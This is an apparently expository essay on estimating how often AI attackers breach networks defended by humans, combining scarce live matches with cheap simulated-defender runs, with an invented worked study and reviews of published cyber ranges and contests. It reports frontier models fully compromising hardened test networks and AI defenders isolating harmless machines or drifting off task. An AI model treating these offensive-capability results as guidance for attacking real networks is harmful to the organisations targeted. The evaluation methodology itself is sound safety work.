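# Combining cheap simulated-defender runs with scarce live human defender matches

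## The quantity to estimate and the two kinds of data

Government institutes and AI companies test how well AI systems can break into computer networks, and the results inform decisions about which models to release and with what safeguards. In most of these tests, nobody defends the network. Real organisations have defenders, so the people who rely on the tests want to know how often an AI attacker succeeds against a team that notices it and tries to stop it.

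Answering that directly takes a lot of people's time. An evaluator might manage a dozen contests between an AI attacker and human defenders, but she can run hundreds if a program stands in for the defenders. A dozen contests leave a very wide margin of error, and the simulated runs measure success against the program, which may differ from success against people. Statisticians have several ways to combine the two kinds of data, and all of them require specifying exactly what quantity to estimate and how each kind of data arises.

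### Ranges, matches and outcomes

The contests take place on a cyber range. *Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014), a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, describes a cyber range as a controlled computing environment, generally separate from any working network, that its operators can easily reset. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used one with 37 virtual machines that imitate an organisation's systems for maintenance, purchasing and salaries. Simulated employees email each other and open files on a schedule, so the defender must tell ordinary activity apart from an attack. The range returns to the same saved state before each trial.

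In a standard cyber range exercise, a red team attacks, a blue team defends and a white team referees. *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range* (Vykopal, Vizvary and colleagues, 2017) adds a green team that maintains the infrastructure. In the evaluations considered here, an AI system takes the red team's place. A live match is one contest between that system and human defenders who respond in real time, and a simulated run is one trial against a program that stands in for those defenders.

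The simplest outcome is win or loss. The organisers fix a goal and a time limit beforehand, and the attacker wins if it reaches the goal in time. Finer scores exist, and the choice of score can change which defender ranks higher. Nyberg and colleagues penalised the defender for every machine that the attacker took over and every machine that the defender itself switched off or isolated. Against the more focused of their two attackers, with simulated employees at work, a script that reacted to every alert roughly halved the penalty for attack damage compared with doing nothing (1,479 against 2,883). But its total penalty was 9,525, more than three times that of doing nothing, because it shut down so many harmless machines. A win-or-loss outcome leaves out this information but gives a rate that anyone can interpret.

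Existing exercises do not necessarily produce clean wins and losses, because they are designed for training. Kick has the controllers keep a "paper card" ready, a written notice that lets the lesson go ahead even if the red team's attack fails. Vykopal and colleagues advise referees to give hints when teams get stuck. Both practices make sense for teaching, but either would make the result unreliable as a measurement.

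### The ladder of opponents

An AI attacker can face anything from no defenders to a full security team, and it helps to rank these possibilities by the strength of the defense.

At the lowest level, the attacker faces vulnerable machines with no defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) calls such a range static because nothing changes unless the attacker changes it, and the exercise becomes a puzzle with a fixed solution. The next level is automated protection alone, meaning security software that blocks or flags suspicious activity while nobody reads the alerts.

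A scripted defender is a program that follows fixed rules. Nyberg and colleagues' script checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and applied the matching countermeasure whenever an alert pointed to a step in an attack. They also trained policies over two million simulated steps by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. A trained policy still responds mechanically, but nobody wrote its rules by hand.

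The AI defender is a language-model agent that secures machines, watches for intruders and responds while the attack is under way. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same kind of AI attacker with and without one. Without a defender, the attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of what was possible, depending on the scenario. With AI defenders, the range fell to between 0% and 55%. On one enterprise scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cut the number of machines lost by 45%, while a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster but still lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Because the choice of defender matters this much, a description of a test should say which one was used.

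The human team ranks highest, though human teams also vary in realism. The five people Nyberg and colleagues recruited had experience in log analysis, but they worked with one dashboard and a web form offering two kinds of action. A company's security operations centre, the staff who monitor its alerts, has far more to work with.

Simulated defenders include scripts, trained policies and language-model agents. Fidelity, meaning how closely a trial resembles a live match, tends to rise in that order, as does cost. A higher-fidelity defender is not necessarily harder to attack. For example, a script that shuts down everything suspicious can stop attacks that people would let through. Two defenders with the same average score may also reach it through very different decisions, and *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) starts from this point when comparing human players with automated ones.

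### Where official tests stand

The best-known public tests have included little or no active defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, moved from puzzles to cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the puzzles' faults. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledged that the ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off alerts. A typical range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model gets about ten runs.

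Zero Energy, which AISI made public on December 1, 2026, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run.

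*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the range ran automated endpoint protection (security software on the individual machines) but had no security operations centre and no incident response, whether human or AI. Other conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, one standard Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons, and a fault in the range gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

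The lack of responders seems the most important of these caveats for anyone worried about real companies. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6, which is a long time to be active inside a network. A competent team might have noticed the attacker in the first hour or not at all, and we can't tell which from twelve successes out of twelve. Because the attacker always won, we also can't tell which scenarios would be hard for it.

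In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US policy institute, argue that evaluations must include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, not just passive systems. They add that such tests are significantly more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

### What the live success rate averages over

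A success rate against human defenders is defined only for a given AI attacker, under given rules, over a stated set of scenarios and a stated set of teams.

Write Y(s, t) = 1 if the attacker wins the live match on scenario s against team t, and 0 if it loses. The live success rate, θ, is the average of Y over all the scenarios and all the teams of interest:

θ = E[Y(s, t)]

The symbol E stands for that average. It also runs over the attacker's own randomness, since the same model on the same scenario may win one day and lose the next. Now let X(s) be the result of a simulated run on scenario s, again 1 or 0. The average of X over the same scenarios is the simulated success rate, and the simulation gap, b, is the difference between the two:

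b = E[X(s)] − θ

The gap is positive when the simulated defender is easier to beat than the human teams and negative when it is harder.

The choice of teams can change θ as much as any property of the attacker. Suppose the attacker wins 10% of its matches against experienced teams and 60% against novices. With equal numbers of each, θ is 0.35. If four teams in five are experienced, θ is 0.20 for the same attacker. The choice of scenarios also affects θ, and a narrow range of scenarios can make it unrepresentative. Zero Energy is small and entirely on the company's premises, with no cloud services, which AISI regards as unusual today.

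The number of results is therefore a poor guide to how much can be learned from a study. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2020) reports that Locked Shields, NATO's annual defence exercise, had 22 blue teams in 2018. Running an AI attacker against all of them in the same scenario would produce 22 outcomes, which would show a great deal about how teams differ but nothing about how scenarios differ. Having one team play 22 scenarios would have the opposite weakness, and the team would also get to know the attacker.

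### What a live match costs

Published exercises give the best idea of what live matches cost, although most report time and headcount rather than money. For a full live exercise, Kick allows 6 to 12 months of planning, 2 to 3 months of build-up and 7 to 14 days of play. Vykopal and colleagues describe a much leaner one-day exercise at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic for 50 participants, including six blue teams. Preparation still took months, and the organisers held a full dry run with test teams before the real event. Six runs between 2015 and 2017 trained about 120 people, roughly 20 per run, which suggests that more than half of the 50 participants were there to run the exercise. Repeats were far cheaper than the first run, and after one or two of them the organisers could skip the dry run.

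So the first match takes months, and later ones mainly take up the working time of skilled people. A manual from NÚKIB, the Czech national cyber security agency, gives 5 teams of 4 people as an example of a small exercise and 25 teams of 10 to 100 as an example of a large one. Locked Shields runs for two days of eight hours each, and an AI attacker that needs 15.4 hours would fill nearly all of that. A match of that length would take a team of four about 62 hours of combined working time, and a dozen would take about 740 hours, not counting referees. This assumes that the attacker takes as long against human defenders as it did with no defenders, but it could take more or less time. Evaluators may be able to share this burden with events that already take place. NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn brought AI agents into its training in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords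 Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*).

Simulated runs need very few people. Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 two-hour episodes, around 30 for each automated defender, and let the range settle for half an hour before each one. That comes to about 335 hours, or two weeks of continuous running. By comparison, they tested five human operators.

Simulated-defender runs still cost money. A long run on one of AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with the Claude Opus models of late 2025 and early 2026, and a little over $1 with the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so 300 such runs would cost about $50,000, and a language-model defender would add to that.

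### An invented study

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has a large pool of scenarios. She draws 12 at random and plays each one live against a human team, then plays the same 12 against a simulated defender. Scenarios with both a live and a simulated result are called paired matches. Finally, she draws 300 more scenarios from the pool and plays those against the simulated defender only. In the usual notation, n = 12 and N = 300.

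The paired matches come out like this:

| | Attacker won simulated run | Attacker lost simulated run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker won live match | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Attacker lost live match | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The attacker wins 180 of the simulated runs on the 300 further scenarios, a rate of 0.60. That is close to the 7 out of 12 (0.58) in the paired matches, as expected if the 12 were a random draw.

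### Twelve matches on their own

The live matches alone give an estimate of 4/12, or 0.33. How far off might it be?

Variance measures how much a result differs from trial to trial. For a win-or-loss outcome with win probability p, it equals p(1 − p). An even contest has a variance of 0.25, while one that the attacker wins nine times in ten has a variance of 0.09, because the result is usually the same.

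Averaging over more matches reduces this noise. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average, due to chance alone. For an average of n independent results, it is √(variance / n). If both sides are equally likely to win, the standard error is 0.10 after 25 matches and 0.05 after 100, so halving it takes four times as many matches. For the evaluator's 12 matches, it is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 12) = 0.136.

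A 95% confidence interval puts a lower and an upper limit on θ. Over many repeated studies, at least 95% of the intervals the method produces must contain the true value. The share that do is the method's coverage. With so few matches, the safest choice is the exact interval, which keeps every value of θ under which the observed data would not be too surprising. For example, 12 wins in 12 runs on Zero Energy give an exact interval from about 0.74 to 1, so the true win rate there could still be three in four despite the perfect record.

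For 4 wins in 12, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.65. If θ were 0.10, the attacker would win four or more of the twelve matches only about one time in forty, and if θ were 0.65, it would win four or fewer about as rarely. The data are therefore consistent with an attacker that loses nine matches in ten and with one that wins nearly two in three, and I doubt that any decision about releasing a model would be the same in both cases.

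Bayesian statistics expresses the same uncertainty as a probability distribution over θ. The evaluator starts with a prior, which describes what she believes before the matches, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, which describes what she should believe afterwards. For win-or-loss data, a convenient prior acts like a record of imaginary earlier matches. Suppose her prior is equivalent to 3 wins in 5 matches, an average of 0.60. After 4 wins in 12 real matches, the posterior is equivalent to 7 wins in 17, an average of 0.41. The estimate has moved most of the way towards the observed win rate of 0.33 because 12 real matches outweigh 5 imaginary ones. It is much harder to decide how many imaginary matches a set of simulated runs should count as.

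### Adding the simulated runs

In the paired matches, the attacker won live in 4 of the 7 scenarios where it had beaten the simulated defender and in none of the 5 where it had lost, so the simulated results carry some information about the live ones. Correlation measures how closely two quantities are related on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect proportion. The correlation here is ρ = 20/√(7 × 5 × 4 × 8), or about 0.60.

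A measurement can correlate perfectly with the truth and still be biased, meaning that its long-run average differs from the truth. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high has this problem, and taking more readings does not reduce the error. The evaluator's simulated defender also seems to be biased, since the attacker beat it in 7 of 12 scenarios but beat the human teams in 4. The estimated simulation gap is 3/12, or 0.25.

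If she counts live and simulated trials alike, she gets 4 + 7 + 180 = 191 wins in 324 trials, an estimate of 0.59 with a standard error of 0.027. Without the simulated runs, she would need about 300 live matches to get a standard error that small. In Bayesian terms, she is treating all 312 simulated runs as if they were earlier live matches.

The formula for the standard error accounts only for chance. It assumes that all 324 trials share one success rate, but 312 of them, or 96%, are runs against the simulated defender. The pooled figure therefore estimates θ + 0.96b. If b is 0.25, it overshoots the live success rate by 0.24, about nine times the stated standard error. More simulated runs would make the standard error more misleading. With 3,000 further runs instead of 300, at the same success rate, the standard error would fall below 0.01 while the estimate settled at 0.60, the success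 rate against the simulated defender.

The pooled figure could still be right by chance. The gap of 0.25 is based on three scenarios, and 0.59 is just inside the interval from the live matches. But no number of simulated runs could show whether the figure is right, because b is a difference between simulated and live results, and only the 12 live matches contain information about live results.

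## How closely simulated defenders match human ones

The evaluator estimated a simulation gap of about 0.25 from 12 paired matches, with a large margin of error. Few published comparisons of automated and human defenders are available to help her judge whether that gap is unusual. The existing ones measure different things, partly because a program can resemble a human team in one respect and differ from it in others.

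### Four kinds of resemblance

A simulated defender can match human ones on average, meaning that the attacker beats the program as often as it beats people over the whole set of scenarios, so b is zero. It can also rank attackers the same way, so that those that do better against the program also do better against people. Match-by-match correlation (ρ) is high when an attacker tends to beat the program in the same scenarios in which it beats people. Finally, the program may defend as people do, making similar decisions on similar evidence about which alerts to ignore, when to isolate a machine and how much disruption to accept.

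A simulated defender can match the human average without matching human results in each scenario. Suppose the evaluator in the invented study swaps in a different program, and the attacker wins 4 of the 12 simulated runs, as many as it won live, but in four scenarios where it lost live. The average win rates are equal, but the correlation across scenarios is −0.5, so the program would mislead her about which scenarios are dangerous.

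A simulated defender can also rank attackers correctly while getting every success rate wrong. Suppose one attacker wins 20% of its live matches and another wins 40%, but they win 60% and 70% against the simulated defender. The simulated results correctly show which attacker is more dangerous but overstate how often each one beats human defenders. If the attackers instead won 40% and 20% against the simulated defender, their average would be exactly right, at 30%, but their order would be reversed. Even a correct ranking doesn't show which scenarios either attacker wins.

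The original program in the invented study has a correlation of 0.60 despite a gap of 0.25, so correlation does not require equal averages. But when the only results are wins and losses, a gap between the averages limits how high the correlation can be. The attacker won 4 live matches and 7 simulated ones, and every live win came in a scenario it also won in simulation. With those totals, 0.60 is the highest correlation possible. A finer score, such as the number of machines lost, does not have this limit. If the program always lost exactly two more machines than the human team, the correlation would be perfect even though the program was wrong by two machines every time.

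A simulated defender that copies a human team's decisions exactly but takes two seconds over each one instead of twenty minutes will stop attacks that people would be too late to stop, so its average result will differ from the human team's. It might also rank attackers wrongly, because its speed greatly hinders an attacker that relies on speed but barely affects one that avoids setting off alerts. If it stopped every attack, its results would never vary and so could not correlate with human results.

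Defenders with equal results can also behave differently when conditions change. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, compared two rule-based defenders that detected the same share of attacks. When the researchers changed the log format, their results diverged. The loss came from how the defenders interpreted the new logs, not from their ability to recognise attacks.

How simulated defenders need to resemble human ones depends on the evaluator's purpose. Pooling live and simulated results requires both to have the same average. Methods built on paired matches can correct for a difference in averages, but they gain precision only when live and simulated results are correlated. Comparing two models requires simulated matches to rank them in the same order as live ones. Defending in the same way as humans matters mostly because it is the best reason to expect these three properties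 to hold in scenarios that nobody has played live.

### Five people and three programs on one range

Nyberg and colleagues, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, provide the most direct published comparison, because the same attacker faced both human defenders and defender programs on the same 37-machine network. The attacker was Lore, a red-team tool that uses machine-learning models and hand-written rules, not a language model, to pick actions from a configured pool. Lore ran in a guided setting, where it ignored every machine off the fastest route to the payroll server, and an exploratory setting, where it chose targets more at random and had more actions available.

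The defender's penalty for each episode has two parts, an attack cost and a defence cost. Both are based on each machine's ratings, from 1 to 5, for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The attack cost adds up the confidentiality and integrity ratings of every machine the attacker controls at each time step. The defence cost adds up the availability rating of each machine the defender has switched off and half the availability rating of each machine it has cut off from other parts of the network.

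The automated episodes used the script, two trained policies and a control that did nothing. One of the policies had a 1% rate of false and missed alerts added to its training. Five people did the same job, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one. All five had simulated employees on the network, so the fair comparison is with the programs' episodes under that condition:

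| Defender | Attack cost, exploratory | Attack cost, guided | Defence cost, exploratory | Defence cost, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 0 |
| Human operators | 1,806 | 2,141 | 1,069 | 815 |
| Script | 2,050 | 1,479 | 10,107 | 8,046 |
| Trained policy | 1,815 | 1,435 | 12,456 | 11,770 |
| Policy trained with noise | 3,032 | 1,655 | 5,565 | 4,157 |

Against the exploratory attacker, all three programs had a higher attack cost than the human operators, although the trained policy was only 9 points higher. Against the guided attacker, all three had a lower attack cost than the humans, by 486 to 706 points. If attack cost stands in for attacker success, the simulation gap has opposite signs in the two settings.

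Testing only in the exploratory setting would have made the trained policy seem an almost perfect substitute for a human defender. Averaging over the two settings would also have hidden errors. The script's attack cost is 14% too high in one setting and 31% too low in the other, so its average comes within about 11% of the human average.

The two attackers also ranked differently. People lost more to the guided attacker, while every program lost more to the exploratory one. Taken at face value, this means that someone relying on the programs would have picked the wrong attacker as the more dangerous.

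The comparison has very little human data, however. The three people who faced the guided attacker had attack costs of 1,568, 2,393 and 2,462. A standard 95% interval for their average runs from about 900 to 3,400, which includes the results for all three programs and even the undefended network. With only two people, the interval for the exploratory setting runs from zero to about 5,000. The 335-point difference between the two human averages is smaller than its own standard error, about 380, and different people faced each setting. The reversed ranking might therefore be due only to chance in which people faced which attacker. The study does establish that the gap changes with the attacker, since the programs' own results shift so much between settings. Whether a correction worked out against one attacker carries over to another is a separate problem.

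Five people are enough, however, to show that the programs had higher defence costs. The people's defence costs ranged from 606 to 1,075, while the lowest average for any program was 4,157. Against the exploratory attacker, the script's defence cost was over nine times the people's (10,107 against 1,069). The trained policy kept its attack cost within 1% of theirs by incurring nearly twelve times their defence cost. These programs stop attacks largely by switching off or isolating machines that are working normally, and a company would soon overrule a security team that did that.

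False alerts explain much of the difference. Ordinary activity by the simulated employees sets them off, and the human defenders were much better than the programs at ignoring them. Adding the employees about doubled the script's total cost against the guided attacker, from 4,721 to 9,525. It also raised the script's attack cost from 931 to 1,479, possibly because the attacker had more time while the script dealt with harmless machines.

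The same programs had performed far better in pure simulation. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), an earlier paper from the group, tested them on a modelled network with no real machines. Doing nothing came last there, with a cost of about 81,000 against 6,000 for the script when there were no false alerts. A 1% false alert rate raised the script's cost to about 62,000. On the range, where Nyberg and colleagues measured a rate of 3.3% with employees present, doing nothing had a lower total cost than the script in both settings. So part of the gap between the simulation and the range came from the false alert rate, which an evaluator could measure without human defenders before a live match.

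The do-nothing defender also served as a control. During some early rounds, a fault left Lore barely attacking, and the team attributed its poor results to good defending. They discovered the fault only when the do-nothing defender also did well. From then on, they began each day with an undefended run to confirm that the attacker worked. Any comparison of live and simulated success rates needs the same check, because a broken attacker loses to every defender and makes two very different defenders look alike.

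For AI attackers, the study's main limitation is Lore. A language model can read an error message, work out that someone has blocked it and try something else, and human defenders may handle that better or worse than a scripted one does. The human operators also had more basic tools than a professional security team would. The table reports cost rather than win rate, so it gives no value of θ or b for use in another study.

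*Bounded Reasoning* offers similar evidence about attackers, in a much more abstract setting. Its human participants defended a six-node network against a trained attacker for 40 rounds. In separate, fully automated tests, which ran for 2,000 steps each on networks of two to ten nodes, the type of attacker affected the results more than the type of defender. The paper warns that the automated tests cannot replace the sessions with people.

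### Language models on both sides

Researchers have mostly tested language-model attackers against language-model defenders. The largest such test by number of entrants and matches is CyberArena, a tournament designed by researchers from 2077AI, UC Berkeley and other institutions, in which 12 combinations of model and supporting software played 466 valid matches. According to 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, two agents each run a copy of the same service and attack the other's copy while protecting their own. A match has three rounds of 20 minutes. New targets appear in every round, but earlier repairs stay in place.

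The researchers first gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open Chinese model GLM-5.3 two attempts at each of 40 undefended tasks. All three solved the same 30. In contested matches on those 30 tasks, the models' capture rates had fallen to 52%, 37% and 35% respectively by the third round.

That is a drop of 48 to 65 percentage points from a perfect score, so the solo results badly overstate success against an opponent who responds. The three models also scored differently against defenders, though they had tied in the solo tests by solving every task in that group. Once attackers are good enough to win every time, an undefended test therefore can't accurately estimate their average success against a defender or rank them.

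The defenders may not account for the whole drop. Each agent had to attack and defend at the same time in short rounds, so attackers spent some of their time on their own service. The organisers also chose the pairings that would be most informative about the models' abilities, so the models did not all face the same mix of opponents. The capture rates are best read as results against a particular set of AI agents.

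CyberArena had no human players, so it is unknown how closely its simulated defenders resemble human teams. In the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol typically deployed its first repair after 2.3 minutes, and the other models took between 3.9 and 12.3 minutes. Few human teams could find and fix a flaw in unfamiliar code that quickly. But human defenders might notice an intruder by its behaviour without understanding the flaw. The first difference favours the models and the second favours humans, and it is unclear which is larger.

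CyberArena's scoring at least discourages the overreaction seen on the Swedish range. A third of each match score depends on keeping the service working, so an agent that protects itself by shutting everything down loses points immediately. The organisers check the service's functions as well as whether it is switched on.

In an earlier experiment, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ran AI attackers and AI defenders at the same time in attack-and-defence contests, in which every team protects its own machines while attacking identical ones. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the defenders repaired 54.3% of vulnerabilities across 23 contests, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases, a statistically significant lead for the defenders. The lead was no longer significant when a defender had to keep its services available and prevent every intrusion to count as successful. A simulated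 success rate can therefore change a great deal with the definition of a win, even if both sides play the same way. Live and simulated matches need the same definition, including the same rule about disruption, before anyone compares their averages.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, tested larger networks and produced the 0% to 55% range for attacker success against AI defenders. Most of the authors work for the security company Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which supplies cyber ranges to governments and armies, so both companies have a commercial interest in ranges with AI defenders. The 55% appears to be the 6 machines the attacker took on an enterprise network defended by Claude Opus 4.6, divided by the 11 it took with no defender. Several less successful defences fall outside the range. The smaller defender model lost 11 of 13 machines, or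 85%, and on another test network a defender guarding only one machine let the attacker capture 4 of 6 targets.

The paper's own controls make the enterprise result less certain. The attacker took 11 machines in one undefended session and 6 in the other, where crashed workstations had put some targets out of reach. It also took 6 with Claude Opus 4.6 defending, so the 45% reduction is relative to the undefended session in which the attacker took 11. The attack took about three times as long with the defender present (12 hours and 9 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 11 minutes), which is better evidence that the defence had some effect.

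The smaller model, alias2-mini, barely slowed the attacker, which finished in 4 hours and 45 minutes. Alias2-mini noticed suspicious activity within about 20 minutes and cleaned up traces of an earlier intrusion that the larger model had missed. But it didn't change the important passwords, and it locked itself out of its own machine after four hours. Its instructions had been written for the larger model, which may have put it at a disadvantage. A simulated defender can therefore be active for most of a match and still produce nearly the same result as an empty range.

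On a second network, modelled on a healthcare provider and a government agency, both defenders lost none of the 15 machines, but for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. Alias2-mini put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker. The network's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts protected the machines. The two defenders look interchangeable if judged by this network alone, but on the enterprise network one lost almost twice as many machines as the other.

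The defended runs were also much shorter than the undefended attack. Without a defender, the attacker needed roughly 48 hours over several sessions to take over all of the second network, and in one session of a little over four hours it took only three machines. The sessions had no time limit, but the researchers ended the defended ones after 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes because the attacker had stopped making progress. A score of zero after a few hours is some evidence of a strong defence, but much weaker evidence than a comparison with the 48-hour takeover suggests.

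On two other test networks, with 6 and 30 machines, defenders covering every machine kept the attacker from gaining anything for the full 60 minutes. On the 30-machine network, they did this by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The scoring had no penalty for this, so it counted as complete prevention, although the same behavior badly hurt the Swedish script.

These matches also differ from a contest with people in other ways. The defenders had a 30-minute head start and full documentation of the network. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and the authors acknowledge that this probably made the defenders look better at detection than they are. Most conditions had only one run. The authors compare one of Claude Opus 4.6's oversights to the mistakes of human teams, but no human team played the scenarios. The results are useful for choosing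 a simulated defender and for learning how much that choice matters, but they provide no estimate of b because there is no live result to subtract.

### An AI team among student teams

Unlike the all-AI matches, the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States scores human and AI defenders under the same rules. Students act as administrators of a simulated commercial network while security professionals attack it, according to UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026). In April 2026, ten student teams that had won regional contests competed against a team made up entirely of Anthropic's AI agents. The AI team had up to 32 agents, against eight students on each human team, and finished seventh of eleven, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

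The AI defender placed seventh, behind six student teams and ahead of four. That would put it well inside the range of strong student teams if they had all faced the same attackers. But two members of the red team attacked only the AI team, relying heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the other members attacked the students. Seventh place understates the AI team's ability if those two were stronger than their colleagues, and overstates it if they were weaker.

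The student results have a milder version of the same problem. *nccdc nationals 2026* (qweary, 2026), written by a red-team member, describes a red team of about 30 people split into groups. The writer's group was assigned to attack one of the strongest student teams. If each student team faced different attackers, its ranking depends partly on who attacked it. An evaluator using such an event to measure how human teams differ would need the same attackers to face several teams, or at least attackers assigned to teams at random.

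Earlier entries had other unequal conditions. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude came 10th of 28 in a 2025 qualifying round, in which the red team attacked it less aggressively than it attacked the human teams. Claude then came 6th of 9 in the regional final, where only the student teams had to defend physical devices such as security cameras. The 2026 regional final was closer to a fair test. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) reports that 30 to 40 Claude agents defended the same infrastructure as nine student teams and received the same tasks from the organisers.

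In the 2025 contests, Claude also failed in ways that no human team would. One server played an animation of an aquarium to anyone who logged in. The fish filled Claude's working memory, and after each automatic summary it forgot that it had been trying to log in. In the qualifying round, Claude's status reports eventually turned into philosophical musings and it stopped doing useful work. An attacker could beat a simulated defender like this by outlasting it. That win would be no evidence about human defenders, who get tired but do not fail in this way. However, Claude kept some services running through attacks that hurt the human teams more.

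The evaluator wants to know how often an AI attacker wins. Even with identical attackers, the contest would instead rank defenders, by a final place that combines several things, including stolen data and the tasks that organisers set. The attackers were skilled professionals with AI tools, and the human defenders were students. The contest therefore supports the modest conclusion that in April 2026 a large team of AI agents could defend a network about as well as some good student teams. An AI agent is a plausible stand-in for a student team, but the size and direction of the gap between them are still unknown.

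### People against AI agents at Standoff

The Standoff exercise of October 2026 is the closest to the live matches that the evaluator wants. The Russian security company Positive Technologies ran it at a technology forum with security teams from leading Russian companies (CNews, *ИИ в атаке и защите*, 2026). For eight hours, the teams investigated attacks by people and by autonomous AI agents (Antipov, *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, 2026). They had to reconstruct each attack from its entry point to its goal and determine whether a person or an AI agent carried it out.

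An automated system, MaxPatrol O2, investigated incidents alongside the human teams. The organisers did not publish a ranking or comparable scores for it, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to the professionals' performance on the same attacks.

Judges scored the quality of the investigation and the damage the business would have suffered. They gave more weight to complete evidence for a leak of personal data, and to speed for disrupted equipment. These are sensible measures of a security team, but they give little information about whether the attacker achieved its goal. Antipov gives no success rate for the AI agents. In a September trial, 33 of 310 agents completed a full training attack, but that result has no matching figure for attacks against human defenders.

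Standoff shows that companies across banking, retail, telecommunications and government will have their own security staff defend against AI attackers for a working day. The missing information is whether, in each scenario, the AI agent reached its goal against the human team and whether it reached the same goal against the automated system. A dozen such pairs of results would have the same form as the evaluator's invented table.

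## When borrowed results help and when they harm

No published contest provides a simulation gap that the evaluator could use, so she has to decide how far to trust her simulated runs while knowing b only roughly. Her live estimate of 0.33 is unbiased but has a standard error of 0.136. The estimate of 0.60 from the 300 further simulated runs has a standard error of only 0.028 but an unknown bias. To choose between them or combine them, she needs a measure that accounts for both bias and standard error.

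### Adding up the two kinds of error

Statisticians usually use the mean squared error, which is the squared distance between the estimate and the truth, averaged over many repetitions of the study:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Each estimate differs from the truth by the bias, which is the same every time, plus a random deviation that averages to zero. Squaring this sum gives the squared bias, the squared deviation and twice the product of the two. The product averages to zero, so the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Its square root, which we call the typical error, is on the same scale as θ.

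The live matches alone give an unbiased estimate with a typical error of 0.136. If b is 0.25, the evaluator's estimate from counting all 324 trials alike is biased upward by 0.24. The squared bias is then about 0.058 and the variance about 0.0007, so the typical error is also 0.24. Bias accounts for 99% of the mean squared error, and more simulated runs would shrink only the other 1%.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they add hospital records to a small trial. *Prediction-powered Generalization of Causal Inferences* (Demirel, Alaa and colleagues, 2024) divides the bias of a model trained on such records into three parts. One part comes from having a limited number of records and shrinks as more are added. The other two come from how patients ended up on a treatment and from differences between the patients in the records and those in the trial, and both would remain even with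 infinite records. The simulation gap behaves like these last two, because it comes from the program itself and more simulated runs would not remove it.

### The break-even gap

Suppose the evaluator lets the simulated rate count as m extra live matches, and call these borrowed matches. Her estimate is then a weighted average:

estimate = (n × live rate + m × simulated rate) / (n + m)

For simplicity, assume that the simulated sample is large enough that its noise is negligible, and that its scenarios are separate from the live ones. Let σ be the standard deviation of a live outcome, the square root of its variance. In the invented study, σ is √(0.333 × 0.667), or 0.47.

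The simulated rate is off by b and makes up a share m/(n + m) of the estimate, so the bias is mb/(n + m). Only the live part varies. Its variance is σ²/n, and its share of the estimate is n/(n + m), which enters squared, so the variance of the estimate is nσ²/(n + m)². Adding the squared bias gives

mean squared error = (m²b² + nσ²) / (n + m)²

Borrowing helps if this is smaller than σ²/n, the mean squared error of the live matches alone. Multiplying both sides by (n + m)² turns that condition into

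m²b² + nσ² < σ²(n + 2m + m²/n)

The term nσ² cancels. Dividing by m² and taking the square root leaves the break-even rule:

|b| < σ√(1/n + 2/m)

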